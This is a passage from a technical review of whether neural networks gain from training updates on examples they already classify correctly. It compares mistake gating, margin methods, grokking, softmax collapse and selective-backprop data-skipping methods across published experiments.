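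On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the memorised rule saved nothing when a 121-layer network learned from scratch. The network misclassified almost every image in the first epochs, so nearly all of them entered the memory permanently. The memory causes this limit, because pure gating would skip images as soon as the network classified them correctly.

The memorised rule did save updates when the network was already partly trained. Pache and van Rossum first used ordinary methods to train the network on seven of the classes, reaching 96.2% test accuracy, then added the other three. With some of the earlier layers frozen, the rule learned the new classes in about as many epochs as backpropagation but with about half as many updates. In a version with 500,000 altered copies of the photographs and only the last block of layers trainable, the rule stored about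 56,000 images before accuracy on the new classes reached 85%.

These experiments updated the weights after every image, but most large networks are updated only once per batch of images. The simplest form of gating can skip a batch only if the network classifies every image in it correctly. For a network with 98% training accuracy, this happens in about 52% of batches of 32 images, 8% of batches of 128 and 0.6% of batches of 256. A program could instead collect mistakes until it has enough to fill a batch, but Pache and van Rossum consider this difficult to do efficiently.

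### Skipping only comfortable answers

Other researchers have kept training on correctly classified examples until the network's outputs meet a fixed standard, which requires no memory of past mistakes. *A Faster Learning Neural Network Classifier Using Selective Backpropagation* (Craven, 1997) is an early example. Its network converted English letters into speech sounds, and training skipped any output already within 0.3 of its target, so an example was skipped entirely only when the correct sound's output was above 0.7 and all the others were below 0.3.

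After 100 epochs, the best run had brought 99.7% of the training examples to this standard, compared with 94.8% for ordinary backpropagation, and had taken 38% as long. Accuracy on new words rose by 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points at the two lower learning rates. At the two higher ones, it rose by about half a point in one case and fell by about half a point in the other. Craven attributes the better fit to reduced saturation. Saturation may also have held back the networks in the CB1 comparison.

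Rachkovskij and colleagues also ranked their linear classifiers on three transformed versions of the five real data sets. Across these and the original inputs, the plain perceptron had a mean rank of 6.6 (lower is better). Adding a margin chosen by cross-validation improved this to 4.7. Adding a bias term instead, which lets the boundary move away from the origin, helped about as much, improving it to 4.5. With both, the mean rank was 2.6.

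Requiring too large a margin can give lower test accuracy than requiring none. On artificial data with two inputs, three classes and 500 training examples per class, the plain perceptron reached a test accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.5% when the correct class had to lead by 95% of its own score.

Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, used the same kind of proportional margin in a network that learns without backpropagation. Each neuron in the learned layers belongs to a class. A class's score comes from the squared activity of its neurons, averaged within each layer and then added across layers. The margin is the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the sum of those two scores. The network skips an image if its answer is right and this margin is large enough.

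The correct class had to beat its strongest rival by a margin of 0.10 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which meant scoring about 22% and 11% higher, respectively. When an image falls short of this margin, the rule strengthens connections into the correct class's neurons and weakens those into the strongest rival's, using the activity at both ends of each connection. Average test accuracy was about 98.2% on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. Loverich chose the margins in earlier validation runs but gives no results for a margin of zero or for training on every image, so the accuracies don't isolate the effect of skipping images that met the margin.

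The design handles batches without requiring every answer to be right. For each neuron, it averages only over the images that require a change, then uses only the direction of that average. The update to the affected weights is therefore as strong when one image in a batch of 32 requires a change as when all 32 do.

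## Experiments on what updates to correct examples add

Once a network reaches zero training error, every further update comes from an example it already classifies correctly. Switching to pure mistake gating at that point would stop training, so the network would miss any later improvement. Several groups have measured these late improvements, mostly while studying something else. Their results are only indirect evidence about gating from the start, because a network trained that way might reach zero training error with quite different weights.

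### Margins in deep networks

In a linear classifier, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly widens the margin towards its maximum. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. Their theorem covers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by c^L, where L is the number of layers. Networks of rectified units without bias terms behave this way. Doubling every weight in such a three-layer network makes its scores eight times as large but doesn't change its answers. To remove this effect, Lyu and Li divide the smallest score margin in the training set by |w|^L, where |w| is the length of the vector of all the weights, and call the result the normalised margin.

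They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls again. The argument is short if the loss E is the sum of e^(−m) over the training examples and the steps are infinitely small. No single term can exceed the total, so every score margin m is at least ln(1/E). Lengthening the weights by 1% raises each score margin by about L%, from which it follows that the length r = |w| grows at the rate

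dr/dt = (L/r) × (sum of m e^(−m)) ≥ (L/r) E ln(1/E).

Gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, and that speed is at least dr/dt. So

−dE/dt ≥ (dr/dt)² ≥ (dr/dt)(L/r) E ln(1/E).

Dividing both sides by E ln(1/E) gives the percentage growth rate of ln(1/E) on the left and of r^L on the right. The ratio ln(1/E)/r^L, called the smoothed margin, therefore can't fall, and it rises whenever the weights change direction as well as length. It approaches the normalised margin as the weights grow, because ln(1/E) is at most ln n below the smallest score margin, where n is the number of examples.

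The guarantee is weaker for deep networks than for linear models. A deep network approaches weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for the widest normalised margin, but these weights may not give the widest margin. For rectified units, the proof also holds only for infinitely small steps.

Lyu and Li then trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but it reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for standard double precision to represent. They also report that longer training noticeably increased the distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary. In a fully connected network of rectified units, the normalised margin sets a minimum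 for that distance on the training images, though the true distance can be much larger.

### Test accuracy after zero training error

A wider margin doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new inputs. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image network on seven data sets with cross-entropy for 300 or 350 epochs and measured their test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy when training error first reached zero and at the last epoch, with the change in percentage points.

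| Data set | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 (+0.16) | 99.32 → 99.71 (+0.39) | 99.65 → 99.70 (+0.05) |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 (+0.39) | 93.29 → 93.64 (+0.35) | 94.18 → 94.35 (+0.17) |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 (+0.71) | 94.64 → 95.70 (+1.06) | 95.87 → 95.93 (+0.06) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 (+0.80) | 88.72 → 89.44 (+0.72) | 91.14 → 91.19 (+0.05) |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 (+0.82) | 66.19 → 66.21 (+0.02) | 77.19 → 76.56 (−0.63) |
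| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 (+2.85) | 69.99 → 70.24 (+0.25) | 67.79 → 70.81 (+3.02) |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 (+2.86) | 65.41 → 64.45 (−0.96) | 65.04 → 62.38 (−2.66) |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median change of 0.35 points. Pure gating fell short of backpropagation by a similar amount, about 0.4 points, in the 2023 digit experiments. The average gain was 1.2 points for VGG, 0.3 for ResNet and almost zero for DenseNet, whose large loss on ImageNet nearly cancelled its large gain on STL-10.

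Updates on correct examples may not have caused all of this. Papyan and colleagues treated training error as zero once training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, where the network could still misclassify up to 2,400 of the 600,000 training images. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice during each run, and weight decay kept shrinking the weights throughout. They chose each network's learning rate by test error at the last epoch, which favours that epoch in any comparison with an earlier one.

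Their own explanation is a pattern they call neural collapse. As training continues past zero training error, the last hidden layer's responses to all the training images of a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. The network then in effect picks the class with the nearest point. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the pattern on training images but reports that it does not hold on test images, for example with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Collapse on the training set is therefore a doubtful explanation for better answers on new images.

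Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness with DeepFool, a method that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction. They tested 100 images per network and divided the size of each change by the norm of the image. From the point where training error reached zero to the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 but a mean of 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain.

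### Grokking

In some tasks, almost all the useful learning happens after training error reaches zero. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables produced by simple mathematical rules. A typical task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on perhaps 40% of them. It soon memorises these pairs but does no better than guessing on the rest. Much later, its test accuracy can climb to 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

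Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it fits the training data, isn't confined to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute the delay to large weights, which can give a low training loss while the test loss is still high.

If a network stopped updating on correct examples once it had memorised the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs would stay at chance. Most grokking experiments use weight decay, but in a network without bias terms, weight decay alone would not change this, because shrinking every weight by the same factor rescales the scores and leaves every answer the same. Any change in the answers has to come from the gradients of examples that the network already gets right.

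### When rounding switches the gradient off

Without weight decay, networks often memorise these tables and never generalise. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this to rounding error, which cuts off the gradient on correct examples, much as training only on mistakes does.

To compute cross-entropy, a computer adds up the exponentials of all the class scores, usually after subtracting the largest score from each. When the correct class has the largest score, it contributes exactly 1, and a class whose score is d lower contributes e^(−d). In single precision, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) to 1 gives 1. So once the correct class leads by about 16, or about 36 in double precision, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct class's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

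Networks reach such leads because, after zero training error, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the scores. Prieto and colleagues found that updates soon pointed largely in the direction that only lengthens the weights. The cosine between the updates and this direction reached 0.9 in output layers. Most of the movement that correct examples cause at this stage therefore changes no answers.

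The timing of softmax collapse in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fitted this explanation. With larger training sets and no weight decay, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse began. Double precision delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while half precision made it happen earlier. When the network trained on only 40% of the pairs, it collapsed before test accuracy had improved at all, even in double precision.

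Prieto and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces e^x with x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. For scores of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, while the StableMax values, 21 and 1/21, differ by a factor of 441. Networks using StableMax generalised on three standard grokking tasks without any weight decay, even though their weights kept growing. The second remedy removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, leaving only the part that changes their direction. This largely eliminated the delay in generalisation, and in one case test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps. At least in these tasks, the useful part of a late update is the part that changes the direction of the weights.

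Softmax collapse acts much like mistake gating with the cut-off at a score margin of about 16 instead of zero, except that it leaves tiny gradients on the wrong classes' scores. Prieto and colleagues also set the correct class's gradient to zero by hand, and generalisation stopped in much the same way, although the wrong classes' scores could still receive updates. Pure mistake gating removes more of the gradient, and does so sooner, so a network that has just memorised its training pairs is unlikely to generalise better with it.

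The comparison also shows a weakness in the usual fix for gating, which is to require a fixed score margin. These networks passed a score margin of 16 mainly by enlarging their weights, without having learned the rule, and a required margin of 1 would have been even easier to meet.

How much a network needs these late updates depends on how easily it can memorise. The standard set-up gives each number its own input position, so each pair is a list of 226 zeros and ones with only two ones. When Prieto and colleagues instead represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits, training and test accuracy rose together. Such a network is still making mistakes while it learns the rule, so gating might do it little harm, though they didn't test this.

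### Late robustness that disappears under stronger attacks

Rounding can also make a network seem more robust than it is. In 2024, Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues reported that networks become robust to adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to cause an error) long after fitting their training data. If so, pure gating would give up that robustness too. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the effect and found that most of the apparent robustness was not real.

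They trained four-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST digits for up to 10 million steps. They then changed each pixel of the test images by up to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the slope of the loss. Late in training, the share of attacked images that the networks classified correctly rose sharply, but a stronger collection of attacks, AutoAttack+, reduced that share. With cross-entropy, softmax collapse had left PGD without a useful slope to follow. Rescaling the scores before computing the loss made the attack work much better, and training in double precision removed the late rise.

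In networks trained with squared error, a different problem came from the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Tiny gradients late in training therefore led to steps that were too large. The loss became unstable, and many hidden units stopped responding to any training image. A variant of Adam that limits this effect also prevented the late rise in robustness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet appeared to gain robustness against PGD, but it classified almost no images correctly under the stronger attacks.

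Some robustness remained on MNIST. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even AutoAttack+ may have missed some errors, or that losing hidden units made the network simpler and more robust. They did not retest the networks of Papyan and colleagues or of Lyu and Li. DeepFool follows the slopes of the scores rather than the loss, so rounding in the loss need not affect it, but it can still miss a smaller change to the input that would have caused an error.

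### A loss that rewards correct answers

If updates on correct examples are useful, giving them more weight might help. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with what they call an encouraging loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, cross-entropy is −ln p, and the encouraging loss is

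−ln p + ln(1 − p).

The added term rewards the network more and more steeply as p approaches 1. With two classes, the whole expression equals −m, so its slope is constant and every example gets an equally strong push. This is forced learning, the rule that the Mark I's designers thought worse than error correction. Zhao and colleagues also used milder versions, in which the reward follows the formula up to a cut-off and then continues linearly. The table gives the strength of the push on the correct class's score in a two-class problem.

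| Probability of correct class | Pure gating | Cross-entropy | Encouraging, cut-off 0.75 | Encouraging, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 (right) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 (right) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.99 (right) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |

Accuracy rose in every task they tried, usually by about a percentage point or less.

| Task | Network | Cross-entropy | Encouraging loss |
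|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.42% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 92.34% | 92.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B0 | 93.21% | 94.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 74.39% | 75.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 76.22% | 77.21% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.49% | 76.43% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 77.80% | 78.28% |
| Protein structures | Graph network | 72.32% | 72.76% |
| Chemical compounds | Graph network | 70.53% | 71.04% |

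Translation into English also improved, by 0.41 points from German and 0.63 from French on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations.

In the most informative comparison, on iNaturalist 2018 (photographs of 8,142 species, some with very few examples), accuracy rose with each increase in the weight on correct examples. Focal loss, which gives easy examples even less weight than cross-entropy does, reached 62.9%. Restoring the cross-entropy gradient on examples with p above 0.5 raised this to 63.6%. Cross-entropy itself reached 64.3%, the encouraging loss 65.8%, and a version that rewards only examples with p above 0.5 reached 66.3%. Species with fewer than 20 training photographs gained more than common ones.

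The improvement seems to come partly from better hidden layers. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with each loss, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer from scratch with cross-entropy. The features learned with the encouraging loss gave 92.98% accuracy, compared with 91.69% for the others.

The gains may be slightly overstated. For the image tasks, Zhao and colleagues report each run's best accuracy on the test set, and they also tried several cut-offs. The encouraging loss also produces larger gradients, which changes the effective step size. To check this effect, they doubled the learning rate for cross-entropy, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.34% to 91.53%. Halving the rate for the encouraging loss raised its accuracy from 92.74% to 93.69%. They did not include a control with cross-entropy at half the usual rate, which might also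 have raised accuracy.

The encouraging loss improved robustness less than accuracy under some attacks would suggest. With AutoAttack on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.3% when pixels could change by 0.1, and from 5.0% to 7.6% when they could change by 0.2. A much better result with PGD can't be right. After training on attacked images, the network kept 76.22% accuracy even when the attack could move an image a distance of 30 or 100. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so an attack with either limit could turn any digit into any other, and PGD must have failed to find the errors.

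### Features that the network never learns

Cross-entropy does update on correct examples, but only weakly once their score margins are large. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that even these updates are too weak in some tasks. If one feature is enough to classify most examples, the network learns it first, and the gradients from those examples fade before it can learn other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation".

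In their simplest case, a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When a small shift opens a gap of 0.1 between them, the network relies almost entirely on horizontal position, and its boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this. The result is consistent with Lyu and Li's theorem, because the normalised margin can grow while the boundary stays close to the data.

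Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared score. In a two-class problem with λ = 0.01, the penalty balances the push from the logistic loss at a score margin of about 3.4. Examples with larger margins pull the score back, much as they do with squared error, so one strong feature can't stop the network from learning the others.

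On CIFAR-10, spectral decoupling barely changed ordinary test accuracy (92.9%, against 92.8% without it) but raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 30.1% to 67.7%. Since PGD can overstate robustness, that gain needs a stronger test. Two other tasks tested misleading features without an attack. In the first, digits came in two colours that usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Networks trained with cross-entropy scored 23.7% and those trained with spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% that a network reached on grey images. In the second, networks had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, of whom only 0.85% were blond men. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. For the coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty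 on the test conditions, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

Pure gating would cut off the gradient even earlier, as soon as the dominant feature was enough to classify an example correctly. In the crescent task, that should worsen starvation. The effect on the hair-colour task is less clear, because a network relying on the wrong feature misclassifies blond men, and gating would devote its updates to those examples. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can help when the dominant feature is also reliable in new data, because ignoring weaker features then protects the network from overfitting.

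### Why a higher training loss can help

Some evidence points the other way. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, argue that pushing the loss towards zero makes a network overconfident and harms its performance on new data. Their method, flooding, sets a floor b and replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b.

When the training loss is above the floor, training proceeds as usual. When it is below, the sign of the gradient flips and the update raises the loss. For example, if the floor is 0.05 and a batch has a loss of 0.02, the update moves the batch's examples back towards the decision boundary. Ishida and colleagues report that this improved test performance and did better than early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. If the floor is low enough, the network can still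 classify every training example correctly.

Flooding still updates the weights with correct examples, sometimes to lower the loss and sometimes to raise it, so its benefits are not a reason to skip those examples. Ishida and colleagues think this constant movement takes the network to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and they measured an increase in flatness during flooding. Spectral decoupling also limits the scores while learning from correct examples, and Prieto and colleagues' second remedy removes the direct push towards longer weights. The benefits of all three methods are compatible with the gains from late training, because a network can keep adjusting its boundary without driving its loss to zero.

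The encouraging loss is harder to explain this way, since it pushes scores up without limit and still improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it also doubled the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, from 3.1 to 6.2 percentage points. Overconfidence raises the test loss, but it doesn't by itself change which class the network predicts.

Early stopping sometimes protects accuracy. DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet would have been 2.7 points higher if Papyan and colleagues had stopped training at zero training error. Late updates are most likely to help when the labels follow an exact rule, as in modular arithmetic, and most likely to hurt when the network is fitting noise. But pure gating is a poor substitute for early stopping, because mislabelled examples can dominate its late updates.

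## Large training runs that skip easy examples

Methods for speeding up large training runs usually skip examples on which the network has a low loss or high confidence, rather than every example it gets right. A rule based on correctness doesn't let the programmer control how much training to skip. With 50,000 images and 99.9% training accuracy, a network makes only 50 mistakes, about one for every eight batches of 128. On a harder task, it may get almost everything wrong at first and skip almost nothing. A rule based on loss can keep the same share of examples throughout training, including some that the network gets right by a narrow margin. It also works for tasks in which no answer is simply right or wrong, such as filling in the hidden parts of an image.

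### How much computation skipping saves

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so skipping every backward pass would save at most two thirds. The saving is often smaller, because common software can't easily reuse the first forward pass for the selected examples and has to run a second one. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023), in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, put the cost of a batch of M examples, m of which produce an update, at

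M/3 + m,

where ordinary training costs M. Updating on half the batch therefore costs 83% as much as updating on all of it, and updating on more than two thirds costs extra.

Skipping easy examples may reduce training time by less than it reduces computation. In one experiment in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026), skipping 53.6% of backward passes cut computation by 35.7% and training time by 25.5%. The graphics processor was busy 49% of the time, compared with 68% in ordinary training.

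Graphics processors work most efficiently on full batches. A training run that skips easy examples can collect the remaining ones until they fill a batch, which means fewer updates per epoch, or train on what remains of each batch, which means smaller batches. Balles and colleagues tried both and got similar results.

### Selective-Backprop

Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, introduced Selective-Backprop, which later work often uses as a comparison. They took the idea from the hinge loss. Their program runs a forward pass on each example, finds the percentile of its loss among recent losses, and selects it for an update with probability

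(percentile)^β.

If β = 2, an image whose loss is higher than 90% of recent losses has a 0.9² = 81% chance of being selected. The table lists the chances for other cases.

| Loss percentile | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50th | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90th | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Average over all examples | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Because the rule depends on rank, a network that gets every example right still updates on a third of them when β = 2, whereas pure mistake gating would make no updates.

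Jiang and colleagues compared how long Selective-Backprop and ordinary training took to come within 10%, 20% and 40% of ordinary training's final error. Selective-Backprop was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast on CIFAR-10, where that final error was 2.96%, and about 3.5 times as fast on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographed house-number digits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, it was 1.2 times as fast to the 20% and 40% targets. The paper is inconsistent about whether the method reached the 10% target.

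Keeping fewer examples sped up learning but raised the final error, so ordinary training reached the lowest error given enough time. Final error was 0.92 percentage points higher than with ordinary training when 20% of examples were kept on CIFAR-10, and 2.54 points higher when 25% were kept on CIFAR-100.

A milder test on ImageNet lost no accuracy but saved little time. *Selective Backprop*, a page in MosaicML's documentation for the Composer training library, lists 76.46% accuracy for a ResNet-50 both with and without the method. The method cut training time by 6%, from 5 hours 43 minutes to 5 hours 22 minutes. In a page of the same title from another edition of the documentation, Venigalla warns that quality can be slightly lower after the same number of steps and suggests using the time saved to train for longer.

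### Equal time for every method

A speed-up can be misleading if the selective run and the ordinary run are compared at different points in their learning-rate schedules. Networks usually reach their best accuracy only after the learning rate has fallen to a low value. Suppose the ordinary run takes 24 hours and the selective run completes the same schedule in 16. After 16 hours, the selective run has finished lowering its learning rate but the ordinary run hasn't. The ordinary run would look better at that point if its schedule had also been set to 16 hours.

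*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in several papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, although Jiang and colleagues had also seen the same trends with a constant learning rate and a faster schedule. Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same amount of time and finished lowering the learning rate by the end of it. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, a collection of language tests. The table gives average GLUE scores.

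| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Selective-Backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

RHO loss selects examples on which the model does much worse than a small model trained on separate data. This should avoid garbled text, which has a high loss for both models. Neither method beat ordinary training, though the differences at 24 hours are within the variation between runs.

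The time spent selecting examples explains most of the shortfall. When Kaddour and colleagues excluded that time from a 12-hour budget, so that every method made the same number of updates, Selective-Backprop, which chooses high-loss text, scored 77.9, about the same as the 77.8 for ordinary training, which uses all of the text.

These experiments selected whole sequences of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). An easy sequence can contain a few hard tokens, so another option is to select individual tokens and set the loss on the others to zero. This saves little computation, because predictions for the selected tokens depend on the rest of the sequence and the backward pass still has to go through it. The main use of token selection is therefore to change what the model learns.

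Balles and colleagues compared Selective-Backprop with skipping examples at random, a comparison that Jiang and colleagues had left out. They trained image networks on four data sets and fine-tuned BERT on film reviews. Selective-Backprop did not consistently beat random skipping, and neither did their own method, which chose examples whose combined gradient best matched that of the whole batch. The results were similar when they tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

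Balles and colleagues also found that, in an untrained network, the gradient from high-loss examples was further from the full gradient than the gradient from a random subset. Jiang and colleagues had found that high-loss examples gave the better match after the first epoch. The studies differed in method as well as timing. Jiang and colleagues compared only the gradients' directions, while Balles and colleagues measured distance, which also depends on length. High-loss examples tend to have long gradients, which can point in roughly the right direction and still be far from the full gradient.

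### Progressive Data Dropout

The random control in *Progressive Data Dropout* seems even more damaging to the case for choosing hard examples. Shriram M S and colleagues trained only on examples on which the network's confidence was below 0.3, then made one final pass over the full data set. Their control trained on random examples instead and ended with the same full pass. The table gives test accuracy, with effective epochs in brackets. One effective epoch is as many example updates as the training set has examples.

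| Data set and network | Ordinary training | Low confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 66.32% (200) | 67.15% (24.8) | 71.01% (35) |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | 61.25% (200) | 62.85% (29.6) | 66.07% (41.4) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 59.81% (200) | 60.13% (16.3) | 64.67% (28.6) |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 77.10% (350) | 77.45% (111) | 79.51% (142) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 71.60% (250) | 68.42% (54.6) | 73.25% (98.0) |
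| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.04% (100) | 76.21% (33.0) | 79.18% (46.4) |

The control was supposed to use as many examples as the confidence rule, but it used more in every comparison. In the published algorithm, the control counts the examples in each batch on which its own network's confidence is below the threshold, then trains on that many examples chosen at random. On ImageNet, this gave MobileNet-V2 80% more updates than the confidence rule, which may account for much of the gap of nearly 5 points.

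On CIFAR-100, random selection's extra updates can't fully explain its higher accuracy. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.7 brings the number of updates close to that of the random control at 0.3. With that threshold, EfficientNet-B0 reached 68.80% in 33 effective epochs, 2.2 points behind random selection, and MobileNet-V2 reached 63.31% in 40.8 effective epochs, 2.8 points behind. On CIFAR-10 with the 0.7 threshold, however, ResNet-50 did better with the confidence rule, reaching 88.20% compared with 87.01% for random selection, even though random selection used more updates.

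The low baselines make it hard to know whether these gains would carry over to a well-tuned run. Ordinary training of ResNet-50 reached 59.81% on CIFAR-100, while the much smaller ResNet-18 reached 76.88% in Shoeb and colleagues' experiments. Shriram M S and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.0003 and lowered it after every epoch. Extending ordinary training from 25 to 200 epochs raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by only 3 points. Many changes to the procedure might improve a baseline that gains so little from more training. The ImageNet baselines are more convincing, since ResNet-50's 75.04% is close to MosaicML's 76.46%.

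Accuracy jumped during the final pass over the full data, then fell back towards the baseline if training on the full data continued. The reported figures therefore come from near the peak, after a round of updates on the easy examples, so they don't show how well a network would do if it never returned to those examples.

The confidence rule can skip examples that the network gets wrong, so it is not quite a stricter or looser form of mistake gating. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 and another class 0.6, its answer is wrong, but a threshold of 0.3 still skips the example. The paper's text defines confidence as the probability of the correct class, but its algorithm uses the highest probability of any class, which would skip confident mistakes as well. With EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 66.61% at a threshold of 0.1 to 69.03% at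 0.8, so it helped to train on more of the examples that the network already got right. The algorithm has a setting for training on mistakes alone, but Shriram M S and colleagues give no result for it.

Compute also falls by less than the number of effective epochs. EfficientNet-B0 needed 24.8 effective epochs instead of 200, a reduction of 88%, but training still required a forward pass on every image in every epoch. By Balles and colleagues' formula, this takes as much compute as about 91 ordinary epochs, a reduction of 54%.

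### Dropping examples when their loss settles

Instance-dependent early stopping starts with all the examples and drops each one when its loss settles. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, call such an example "mastered". Their test uses its loss L in three consecutive epochs:

|L(t) − 2L(t−1) + L(t−2)| < δ.

For CIFAR, the threshold δ is 0.001. If an example's losses are 0.0012, 0.0010 and 0.0009, the result is 0.0001, which is below δ, so the program skips the backward pass for that example. It still runs the forward pass each epoch, and the example returns to training if the result rises above δ.

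The rule can drop examples that the network still gets wrong. A loss that stays at 2 counts as settled, as does one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3, because the formula measures only changes in the loss's rate of change. In practice, losses fluctuate most while the network is still learning an example, so the rule drops few examples early in training and many late.

On ImageNet, the method skipped between 29% and 34% of backward passes in four single runs, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. Training was about 1.3 times as fast. These runs returned to the full data for the last tenth of training.

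With a target speed-up of about two, accuracy fell more, from 94.3% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 74.9% on CIFAR-100. Selective-Backprop reduced it further, to 93.0% and 70.6%. Stopping ordinary training early gave the lowest accuracy, 90.4% and 68.7%, but its learning rate fell by only 4% an epoch, so a run cut short ended with a higher rate than a longer run that skipped examples. Kaddour and colleagues warned about this kind of unfair comparison.

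Yuan and colleagues found that random skipping did clearly worse than their rule, which seems to contradict both Balles and colleagues and the CIFAR-100 results above. But their random control dropped a constant share of examples each epoch, while their rule dropped most of its examples late. The result doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right examples from the benefit of training on everything at first.

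### Reweighting the examples that remain

Skipping easy examples changes the direction of the average update as well as its size. *InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this. In each epoch, it drops, with probability r (usually 0.5), each example whose last recorded loss was below the mean. It multiplies the gradients of the remaining low-loss examples by 1/(1 − r).

Suppose five examples affect one weight. Four easy ones each push it up by 1, and a hard one pushes it down by 3, so ordinary training moves it up by 1. If the program drops two of the easy examples, the other three move the weight in the wrong direction, down by 1. InfoBatch doubles the push from the two remaining easy examples, which restores the total to +1. By chance it may drop one or three easy examples, giving +3 or −1, but the average over many draws is still +1. The correction therefore removes the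 bias but adds random variation.

If the network got all four easy examples right, pure mistake gating would drop them and the weight would move down by 3. Reweighting can't correct this, because no easy examples would remain to scale up.

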